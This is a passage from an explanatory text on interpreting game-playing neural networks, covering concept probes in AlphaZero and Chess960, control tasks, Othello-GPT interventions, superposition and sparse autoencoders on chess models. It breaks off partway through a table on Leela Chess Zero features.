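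The researchers chose six strategic concepts from a test set of standard chess positions that experts had labelled. They assembled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept, and had players rated above 2200 label them. They tried three kinds of probe: a sparse concept vector, which is a direction fitted to rank positions with the concept above positions without it; logistic regression, which is similar to McGrath and colleagues' probe for yes-or-no concepts; and a small neural network that uses all the activations in a layer. The first two use only the activations for the network's chosen move.

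The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of two of these probes when trained on standard chess and tested on either game.

| Concept | Concept vector, standard | Concept vector, Chess960 | Logistic regression, standard | Logistic regression, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 77.2 | 70.4 |
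| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 69.2 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 67.9 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 63.3 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 72.6 |

Accuracy fell for every concept with all three kinds of probe, by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. Only four of the eighteen drops exceed ten points, so Lomasov and colleagues overstate the decline when they summarise it as 10–20%. Accuracy for control of the centre fell least with the two probes in the table.

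They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than an abstract understanding of the concepts. Its weaker play in Chess960 supports this, but the probing results alone do not establish it. A probe trained on standard chess may have learned to rely on features that go with a knight outpost only in standard chess. It would then do worse on Chess960 even if the network represented outposts the same way in both games.

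Training the probes on Chess960 should help separate these explanations. When the researchers did this, the concept vectors reached 66% to 76%, no better overall than the probes transferred from standard chess. However, the probes may have had too little data, with only 40 positive examples per concept and 1,024 activations for each. The paper also does not describe the games on which Ruoss and colleagues trained the network, which makes it harder to judge what the network could have memorised.

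Accuracy also fell with depth. In layers 2 to 5, the concept vectors scored around 80–85% on the better-defined concepts, but by layer 15 accuracy was typically 50–65%, not much better than guessing. Lomasov and colleagues describe this as a drift towards "alien representations" and argue that what makes the network strong diverges from how people think about chess.

McGrath and colleagues saw similar declines in AlphaZero for threats, material and imbalance, and their more modest explanations could apply here too. The later layers may no longer need the concept, or may encode it in a form that these probes can't detect. The neural-network probe can in principle detect more complicated encodings, and its accuracy also declined with depth. But it performed worse than the other two probes overall, so this decline is weak evidence that the information is gone.

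The high accuracy in the early layers is also hard to interpret. Lomasov and colleagues report no probes on the raw input or on an untrained network, the two baselines that McGrath and colleagues included in their grids. Without them, it is unclear how much of the 80–85% accuracy reflects what the network learned and how much a probe could have extracted from the raw input alone.

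## What a successful probe does not settle

A probe for open files can score well on a network that does not use open files to choose its moves. The probe may have learned to compute open files itself, from activations that only record where the pieces stand. The network may encode some other property that usually occurs with open files. Or the network may encode open files accurately but not use that information. Researchers check the first possibility by training the probe on a meaningless task to see how much it can learn by itself, the second by testing it on positions where only one of the two properties is present, and the third by changing the activations to see whether the network's output changes.

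### Whether the probe did the work

The best-known check on the probe itself comes from language research. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, a network that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. Probes could predict a word's part of speech from these numbers with about 97% accuracy. This accuracy could mean that ELMo organises words by grammar, or that the probes had learned which words are nouns. Hewitt and Liang note that if the numbers preserve everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

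They therefore built a *control task*, in which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that it kept wherever it occurred. For example, "dog" might always count as a preposition. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising the label of each word. The table gives some of their results for parts of speech, in per cent. As in the Hex study, selectivity is the gap between the scores on the real task and the control task.

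| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger non-linear probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real task, but more than 21 points better on the meaningless one. On a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a non-linear probe did slightly better on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%). Shrinking the probe's hidden layer helped. Dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe, switches off random parts of it during training, but it did not reliably help.

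A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but the control task showed that it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe that memorises. The same problem could affect any study that uses raw accuracy to decide which layer of a chess network best represents a concept.

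The random concept that McGrath and colleagues used as a control in their AlphaZero study is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's control. Each position had its own random number, so nothing a probe memorised about the training positions could help it on the test positions, and even a very powerful probe would have scored about zero. This control can detect overfitting or a leak between training and test data, but not a probe that computes king safety for itself. The simplicity of the linear probe and the comparison with the raw input protect against that. A chess version of Hewitt and Liang's control would tie the random label to something that recurs, such as the square of the white king. The shuffled boards in the Hex study serve much the same purpose, because a powerful enough probe can learn the pattern on them as well as on real boards.

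*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, less than 20 points below its score on the real task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels is due to the probe alone. The labels depend on which word is present, so they are easier to learn from activations that record the word clearly.

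Another proposal, from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), is to replace accuracy with the length of the shortest code one can write for the labels, given the activations. A probe that has to memorise exceptions needs a longer code than one that uses a regular pattern, even if both are equally accurate. McGrath and colleagues list this approach among the possible improvements to their own method.

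Control tasks are still used, and their random labels can expose a probe that memorises. But a probe that reads a real pattern in the network will pass the control task even if the pattern stands for something other than the label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, is therefore too generous in taking high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the target property.

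### Properties that go together

A file is a column of the chessboard, and it is open when it has no pawns. Chess players like to put rooks on open files, partly because rooks have more room to move there. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 positions, picks one rook in each, and labels whether it is on an open file. Suppose also that "rook on an open file" and "rook with seven or more moves" are both true or both false in 960 of these positions.

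They disagree in the other 40. In some, the rook is on an open file, but its own pieces and an enemy piece hem it in. In others, the file isn't open, but the rook has advanced in front of its own pawns to an empty row, where it has seven sideways moves.

Suppose one unit of the network (one number among its activations) is high exactly when the rook has seven or more moves, and nothing else in the layer carries information about open files. A probe trained on the open-file labels will learn to rely on this unit. The table compares how this probe and one that reads a true open-file unit would score on three sets of test positions.

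| Test positions | Unit tracks seven or more moves | Unit tracks open files |
|---|---|---|
| The original 1,000 | 96% | 100% |
| The 40 disagreements | 0% | 100% |
| 40 disagreements and 40 agreements | 50% | 100% |

If the two properties disagree on a share $d$ of the test positions, the probe that relies on the number of moves scores $1-d$. In the original sample $d$ is 0.04, so the scores expected under the two accounts of what the network encodes differ by only four percentage points. Real probes miss by more than that for other reasons, so a score of 95% would fit either account. Testing on new positions from the same source would not help, because the two properties would agree about as often there. McGrath and colleagues make the same point about their own test positions, noting that a confounder (a different property that varies along with the labelled one) carries over to new positions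 just as well as the concept does.

The mixed set is more useful than the 40 disagreements alone, where the number of moves predicts open files perfectly in reverse. A new probe trained only on the disagreements would flip the sign of its weight and score 100%. If the two sorts of disagreement and the two sorts of agreement are all equally common in the mixed set, the number of moves gives no information about whether the file is open. A new probe trained there on this unit alone could do no better than guess. If one trained on the whole layer did much better, the layer would have to contain some information about open files beyond the number of moves.

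This test rules out only the alternative concepts that a researcher has thought of. A network might instead encode whether the rook attacks a square in the opponent's half, or whether friendly pawns are out of the rook's way. Testing each alternative requires a separate set of positions where it differs from the probed concept.

A control task can hold a likely confounder fixed if the researcher already knows what it is. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a language model's chain of reasoning will succeed when researchers transplant them. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only how far along the chain a state is. One control shuffles the real labels among states from the same point in the chain, which leaves that point as predictive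 as before but breaks any other connection between states and labels. All 50 main probes outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.284 in ROC AUC for one language model and 0.263 for the other. The analogous control for king safety would shuffle Stockfish's scores among positions with the same number of pieces, to measure how much of a probe's performance comes from detecting the phase of the game.

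### The choice of examples

The concept that a probe finds can depend on the examples used to train it, because some properties occur together more often in one collection of examples than in another. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested this on a network that classifies photographs by scene, such as bedroom or cornfield. They analysed the same network with two collections of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal.

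One of their methods labels each unit of the network with the concept that activates it most strongly. Of the 123 units they labelled with both collections, 60 received very different labels. Unit 239, for example, was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. Some of these cases might arise because a unit can respond to several unrelated things, but the other collection's label usually scored too low to count as a strong response.

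Another method resembles the chess probes more closely. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a vector on each collection for each of 32 concepts, then compared each concept's two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity was only about 0.08, although the vectors detected their concepts reasonably well, with an average ROC AUC above 85%. The two vectors for "rock" had AUCs of 92.6% and 82.8%, yet their similarity was slightly negative.

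Probes trained for the same concept on two image sets, Pascal and ADE20k, can produce vectors with low similarity, possibly because the sets contain different mixes of images. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones, so whatever usually accompanies a dog also differs. The low similarity undermines the idea that training a probe finds *the* direction for a concept. It doesn't prove that the vectors pick out different properties, since in a space with many dimensions several quite different directions may separate the same examples about equally well.

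Their results concern image classifiers, and it is unclear how large the effect would be in chess. They recommend using examples similar to the network's training data, which for AlphaZero would mean positions from its own games. McGrath and colleagues used a fixed set of human positions, which made it easier to compare saved copies of the network, but the correlations between concepts in their data are those of human chess. If human players put rooks on open files in circumstances that AlphaZero avoids, the same probe might pick up a different pattern in AlphaZero's own games.

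### Concepts that the rules tie together

Some correlations come from the rules of chess, so a researcher cannot remove them by choosing better positions. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen in an absolute pin. The queen stands between its own king and an enemy piece, such as a rook, that would attack the king if the queen left the line.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the network responds to the fact that the rook can capture the queen. Ideally the researcher would change only that fact, but moving the queen to safety exposes the king, so "can capture the queen" becomes false and "in check" becomes true. The network's evaluation would change, and the researcher couldn't tell which of the two concepts was responsible. McGrath and colleagues add that the move would alter many other concepts too.

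The researcher could take the rook off the board instead, which avoids the check but changes the balance of material. Putting another piece between the rook and the queen changes that piece's position, and perhaps what it defends. A researcher can find ordinary legal positions with an open file but no mobile rook, or the reverse, but no edit to the board changes only whether the queen is pinned.

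It is hard in practice to establish that a network has exactly the concept on a probe's label and not a similar one, and there may not always be a difference to find. If two descriptions are true of exactly the same legal positions, no test on those positions can distinguish them.

### Whether the network uses the information

Researchers can intervene by changing the board or by changing the activations. For the second approach, McGrath and colleagues describe altering the activations from which a probe reads "can capture the queen", then observing the effect on later layers. Because the board stays the same, the researcher does not have to find a legal position with the right combination of properties. If the network uses the information, its outputs should change in the way one would expect from the change to the concept.

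McGrath and colleagues note that changing the part of a network that researchers believe encodes a concept isn't strictly an intervention on the concept. It tests whether the network uses that part, but showing that the part encodes the concept takes separate evidence. They also warn that an intervention may push the network "far off-distribution", into a combination of activations that no real position produces, where later layers may compute nonsense. A large change in the output might then reflect damage to the network rather than the role of the concept. Smaller interventions reduce this risk, but one that has no effect is also ambiguous, since other parts of the network may carry the same information.

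McGrath and colleagues did not run such interventions in their study, though other researchers have since amplified concept vectors inside AlphaZero, as a later section describes. The most thorough test of a probe by intervention used a simpler board game.

### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Every move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore determines the board, but reconstructing it takes some work because a disc may change colour many times.

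In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The model has eight layers, with 512 activations for each move, and a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square where a player can place a disc. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check whether it had memorised the games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02% on data that included all four openings.

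Unlike AlphaZero, Othello-GPT is trained to predict sequences of moves, not to win, so its training did not push it to distinguish good moves from bad ones. It also never received the board position, which AlphaZero gets as input. Finding the positions of the pieces encoded in AlphaZero therefore shows only that the network has kept information from its input, whereas Othello-GPT had to compute those positions.

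Li and colleagues trained probes on Othello-GPT to classify each square as empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than their 26.7% error rate on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer. On the untrained network, these non-linear probes were wrong on about 26%, so flexibility alone does not explain their success on the trained one. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but in an essentially non-linear form.

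Li and colleagues then tested whether the network uses the board representation that the probe had found. They picked a square, for example one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated this in each of the later layers in turn, because changing only one would leave information about the original board in the others. If the network uses the representation, its predictions should switch to the moves that are legal on the altered board. Li and colleagues took the network's $N$ most probable moves, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. Across 1,000 cases, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the intervention to 0.12 with it.

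In another 1,000 cases, the boards were ones that no sequence of legal moves can reach, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This partly answers the worry about pushing a network outside its normal range, because Othello-GPT's training included no such boards, yet its predictions on them remained coherent and followed the rules.

#### Black and white, or mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, so Black's discs are "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. The table gives the probes' accuracy at the best layer, in per cent.

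| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common state of the square at that move | Black, white, empty | 61.8 |
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

With the new labels, a linear probe did better than the non-linear probe had done with the old ones. The new labels help because a linear probe cannot compute a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let $m$ be $+1$ if the disc belongs to the player to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be $+1$ on Black's turn and $-1$ on White's. The disc is black exactly when $mt = +1$. A linear probe with access to $m$ and $t$ computes a sum $am + bt + d$, which would have to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The sums for the two black cases, $m=t=1$ and $m=t=-1$, add up to $2d$, so $d$ would have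 to be positive. The sums for the two white cases, where $m$ and $t$ have opposite signs, also add up to $2d$, so $d$ would have to be negative. No weights satisfy both conditions, but a probe with a hidden layer can compute the product.

The old linear probes' scores are about what one would expect if the network stores $m$. If 53% of squares are empty, a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time. Nanda and colleagues' linear probe for black and white scored 75.0%, and Li and colleagues' probe scored 79.6%.

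Nanda and colleagues also changed the network's predictions with a much simpler method. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at every layer. Errors fell from an average of 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with Li and colleagues' method (0.12). Adding the "empty" direction instead erased a disc and reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02. The method worked well only when they applied it to enough layers.

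Other researchers have reached similar results. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes for "my piece" and "your piece" succeed even on a single-layer Othello network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the work to seven kinds of language model, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and claims more direct evidence that they learn the board.

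Nanda and colleagues warn that probing risks "projecting our preconceptions". In Othello, which moves are legal depends on whose turn it is, and the same rule applies to both players. "Mine" and "yours" are therefore more convenient categories for predicting legal moves than black and white, which seem the obvious ones to someone looking at the board. AlphaZero's designers built similar categories into its input, which lists the pieces of the side to move separately from its opponent's and turns the board around when Black is to play. Othello-GPT learned a similar representation in training.

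#### What the interventions leave open

The interventions do not show whether the network's own concepts are "mine" and "yours" or "black" and "white", because interventions with the black-and-white probe changed the predictions almost equally well. On any given turn, changing a disc from white to black also changes its owner, so both descriptions predict the same effect. The evidence for "mine" and "yours" is that a linear probe can read them, and that some of the network's attention heads (the components that gather information from earlier moves) attend only to the current player's own moves or only to the opponent's. These heads switch between odd and even moves as the turn changes, as expected if the network tracks owners and not colours.

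Even if we prefer linear encodings, whether an encoding is linear depends on which quantity we say it encodes. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates the gravitational force between two objects and has a unit equal to the square of the distance between them. One could call this a non-linear encoding of distance, or a linear encoding of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder".

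Whether the network uses its record of the board also has no simple answer. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest layer at which the network's predictions of legal moves were right. From about the middle of the game, the predictions were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. Late in the game there are few empty squares and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. Yet interventions on the network's record of the board still worked in late positions, cutting the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways to arrive at its predictions, or that it makes a rough prediction early and uses the board to refine it.

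Linear probes also revealed an unexpected concept, which discs had just changed colour. Subtracting this "flipped" direction reduced the errors on the altered board from 1.69 to 0.49. The network can't use the concept to update the board move by move, as a person following the game might well do, because it would need as many layers as there are moves. The concept's role in the network's calculation is unclear.

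The information a network uses also depends on what it learned to predict. Li and colleagues trained a second version of Othello-GPT on about 112,000 championship games, where players were presumably trying to win. They then measured how much changing each square altered the probability of the network's preferred move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. In the championship version, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy. The probes read the board less accurately from this second network, with an error rate of 9.4% at best. Both networks encode the board to some degree, but they appear to use it differently. The section on useful distinctions discusses a related later test of which Othello boards a model treats alike.

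### When the mapping can be arbitrarily complex

The Othello interventions are persuasive partly because the link between the activations and the board is simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a successful intervention proves little if researchers place no limit on how complex the link can be.

*Causal abstraction* is a method of testing whether a network follows a particular algorithm. The researcher writes down an algorithm with intermediate steps and trains a mapping that assigns part of the network's activations to each step. To test a step, the researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the part assigned to that step with its value from a second input, and lets the network finish. If the network follows the algorithm, its output should match the algorithm's output after the same replacement. The share of cases where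 the two outputs match is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

This looks like a stronger test than probing, because it requires the network to behave as the algorithm predicts. But Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect mapping between any algorithm and any network exists under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text or for chess positions.
- Each layer's activations differ for every input, so that no information about the input is lost.
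- Each layer has some setting of its activations that produces any desired output.
- The network is large enough, and suitably arranged, for its parts to line up with the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every input leaves a distinct trace in the activations, so a sufficiently complex mapping can identify the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and select activations that lead to the required output. The algorithm then fits the network perfectly, but only because the mapping contains the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues found good matches even in experiments where the network could not do the task, so the last assumption did not hold.

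In one task, Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm they tried to match to the models first determines the order of the names and then chooses between them. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet with a non-linear mapping the algorithm could be made to fit them too. The match also reached 100% on untrained models with random parameters, at every size.

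In the largest model, the skill began to emerge around step 3,000 of training. The most complex mapping gave nearly perfect results before, during and after this point, so it could not show when the model learned the skill. Results from linear mappings followed the model's performance much more closely. On a different task, comparing two pairs of inputs, the most complex mapping also reached over 80% on an untrained network.

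The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone could find it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear mappings on sentences with one set of names, the mappings failed on sentences with other names. They did work on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the failure. The researchers suggest that tests of generalisation to unfamiliar inputs should be central to this kind of research.

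The Othello results are better supported than these. Li and colleagues' non-linear probe did poorly on an untrained network, while Sutter and colleagues' mappings did perfectly on one. Li and colleagues' interventions also worked on boards that could not occur in any game. Nanda and colleagues used only linear probes and simple addition, which makes it less likely that the method itself produced the answer. But linear mappings can also have this problem. In some of Sutter and colleagues' tests, they scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which implies that they had partly learned the task themselves.

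Restricting the mapping to linear functions avoids the theorem, but it assumes that networks store concepts as directions. Sutter and colleagues lean towards this assumption because the linear mappings tracked the model's performance, but they admit that they cannot justify it formally. The chess probes also depend on it. If a linear probe fails to find king safety in a late layer of AlphaZero, the assumption implies that the information is gone. Without the assumption, researchers have no principled way to decide how complex a probe to try before giving up.

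## Overlapping features and the search for a network's basic units

A probe starts from a label, so it can find only distinctions that someone thought to look for. To find an agent's own concepts in its activations, a researcher would have to identify the network's basic units first and then work out what each one tracks. The obvious candidates are single activations, often called neurons. McGrath and colleagues examined some of these in AlphaZero, using 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games to calculate which pieces on which squares tend to occur with a high value of a given activation.

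A few activations had simple descriptions, such as one that tracks opposing pawns in the centre from the first layer to the last. Others were harder to describe. One activation in the first layer, linked to the square e4, is high when a bishop or queen stands on d5 and also when a rook or queen stands on e3. A piece of the right type on either square attacks e4, so the neuron may respond to one thing, an attack on e4 from certain directions, rather than to two unrelated things. Whether it has one meaning or two depends partly on which descriptions we find natural.

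Researchers call neurons that respond to several different things polysemantic. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as an explanation for these neurons. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes superposition as a network representing more features than it has neurons. The network gives each feature its own direction in activation space, but because there are more directions than dimensions, some must overlap.

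### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two activations, $a$ and $b$, and the network needs to store three features, each either on or off. It can give each feature an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two arrows:

$$\mathbf{d}_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad \mathbf{d}_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad \mathbf{d}_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

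The layer's activations are the sum of the arrows for the features that are on. To read feature 1, a later layer or a probe multiplies each activation by the matching entry of $\mathbf{d}_1$ and adds up the products. The overlap between any two arrows, calculated the same way, is $-0.5$, so each other feature that is on lowers the reading of feature 1 by $0.5$.

| Features that are on | Activations $(a, b)$ | Reading of feature 1 |
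|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |

When all three features are on, their arrows cancel, so the layer looks the same as when all three are off. In every other case, a readout that treats any value above 0.25 as "on" is right about feature 1. If each feature is on in 5% of positions, independently of the others, all three are on in one position in 8,000. Superposition therefore causes few errors as long as the features are rarely on at the same time.

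A linear probe does worse because it cannot apply a cut-off. If the features are independent and equally common, the best weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ predicts feature 1 with an $r^2$ of only 2/3, however rare the features are. A network can therefore store a feature and read it almost perfectly even when a graded prediction of that feature gets a mediocre score.

The same activations can be described more simply with the two axes, since every point in the plane is exactly some amount of $a$ and some amount of $b$. Here $b$ looks polysemantic because it rises with feature 2 and falls with feature 3. Three arrows at 120 degrees can also describe every point, and so can the same arrows rotated by 40 degrees. Only many points together can give a reason to prefer one description over another. If most of them lie along the three original arrows, those arrows describe each of these points with one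 number, while the axes or the rotated arrows usually need two. If the points are spread evenly over the plane, no set of three arrows is better than its rotations.

### Factors in AlphaZero's activations

McGrath and colleagues tried to find units in AlphaZero without labels by using *non-negative matrix factorisation*, which splits a large table of numbers into a small set of reusable patterns. The researchers treated each square's 256 activations at a layer, none of which are negative, as one row and stacked the rows from 10,000 positions into one table $\mathbf{Z}$. They then looked for 36 patterns, called factors, and a set of weights that say how much of each factor each square contains. If $\mathbf{F}$ holds the factors and $\mathbf{\Omega}$ the weights, the method minimises

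$$\lVert \mathbf{Z} - \mathbf{\Omega}\mathbf{F} \rVert^2 \quad \text{with } \mathbf{\Omega}, \mathbf{F} \ge 0 .$$

Because no number may be negative, factors cannot cancel each other, so they tend to look like parts of a whole. To interpret a factor, the researchers coloured each square of a chessboard by its weight and looked for a pattern across 50 random positions.

Some patterns are clear. Factors in several layers track the diagonal moves available to the player or the opponent. In the first layer, such a factor covers only moves of up to three squares towards the upper right, which is consistent with information needing several layers to cross the board. A factor in layer 3 counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square, which would help the network work out exchanges. Another factor appears to mark good moves for the player, including capturing an undefended queen.

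However, most factors in later layers remain unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen the wrong number of factors, that activations in later layers may no longer correspond to their own squares, or that the factors may be too complex to understand without tracing how earlier layers produce them. They add that an interpretation is definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input. The method also compresses the activations, using 36 factors for 256 dimensions, so it cannot separate features in superposition, which outnumber the dimensions.

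### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* makes the opposite choice. It is a small network that copies a layer's activations by way of a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Its encoder turns the activations $\mathbf{x}$ into this list, $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$, whose entries are the strengths of its learned features. Its decoder has one direction for each feature, and it rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths. Training minimises

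$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_1 ,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the rebuilt copy. The first part penalises a poor copy, and the second penalises the total strength of the features in use. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, sparsity here means that few features are active for any one input, not that the layer's own activations are mostly zero. Some versions drop the penalty and simply keep the $k$ strongest features, a rule called TopK.

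In the example with three arrows, an autoencoder with three features could recover the arrows exactly if only one feature were on at a time. Its encoder would take the reading along each arrow and set negative values to zero. This method needs no labels, but the result depends on the assumption that the network's features are sparse, on the strength of the penalty and on the number of features the researcher allows.

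The penalty can also lead an autoencoder to learn combinations of a network's features instead of the features themselves. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. An autoencoder with room for nine can learn one feature for each combination, such as "blue square". Suppose the directions for blue and square are at right angles and both have strength 1. The penalty for two separate features is then $2\lambda$. One feature pointing halfway between them needs a strength of only $\sqrt2$, so its penalty is about $1.41\lambda$, and it gives an equally exact copy. Training therefore favours the combined feature, even though the network stores colour and shape separately.

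### Autoencoders on chess and Othello models

Board games are useful for testing sparse autoencoders because a program can check whether a feature matches a fact about the board. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) did this with Othello-GPT and a chess model of the same design in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. The chess model learned from the written moves of 16 million human games, not from self-play, and never saw a board. For each game, the researchers trained more than 500 autoencoders, with 4,096 or 8,192 features each, on the 512-dimensional activations after the sixth of eight layers.

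They used two scores. To compute *coverage*, they found the single feature that best detects each fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and averaged the results. *Reconstruction* measures how much of the board one can recover from features that are at least 95% reliable indicators of some fact. Both use the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with false alarms and misses.

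| Score | Linear probe | Autoencoder, trained network | Autoencoder, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Othello coverage | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The appendix gives lower figures for the chess autoencoders, 0.41 and 0.67, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but by either set of figures they recover less than the probes do. Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many features stand for combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. Together, these features can be used to reconstruct much of the board, though few of them match a single square. The pattern resembles the "blue square" problem, but here the chess model itself may also store common formations as units.

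Results were weaker for more strategic concepts. The table compares a linear probe, the best single feature from any autoencoder, and the best feature from an autoencoder trained on an untrained network.

| Concept | Linear probe | Best feature | Best feature, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
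| Player can capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The high score for having a queen means little, because an untrained network does almost as well. Karvonen and colleagues attribute such cases to concepts that correlate with the move number or with patterns in the written moves. The features for check, forks and capturing the queen do depend partly on training, but the fork feature detects forks poorly.

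Karvonen and colleagues chose which facts to test and acknowledge that their scores depend on researchers' preconceptions. As in Othello-GPT, the chess features usually describe the board in terms of "mine" and "yours", not "black" and "white". One feature seemed to detect a knight on e2 or e7, an odd category for a human player. It makes more sense relative to the player to move, as an opposing knight on the e-file one square from the opponent's back row, which is e7 on White's turn and e2 on Black's.

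### Features in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, is closer to the agents in question because its networks learn from self-play. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) applies autoencoders to it, with a design that favours features that differ between positions. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, went further and decomposed every layer of BT4, a Leela network that plays at grandmaster strength without search. Their tools reproduce each component's output from its input, whereas an ordinary autoencoder only reconstructs the activations it is given. Each layer's tools have 16,384 features for 1,024 dimensions, and 30 of those features are active per square.

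Three chess players rated how consistently each feature or neuron responded to the same thing, on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which method it came from. Features that imitate the network's ordinary layers averaged 4.15, while single neurons averaged 2.05. This is evidence that superposition occurs in a self-taught chess network, or at least that its neurons are hard for people to interpret.

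Lin and colleagues also wrote and tested a rule for each selected feature. In the table, precision is the percentage of a feature's activating squares that fit its rule, and recall is the percentage of squares fitting the rule that activate the feature.

| Rule for the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One of the player's own pawns | 100 | 100 |
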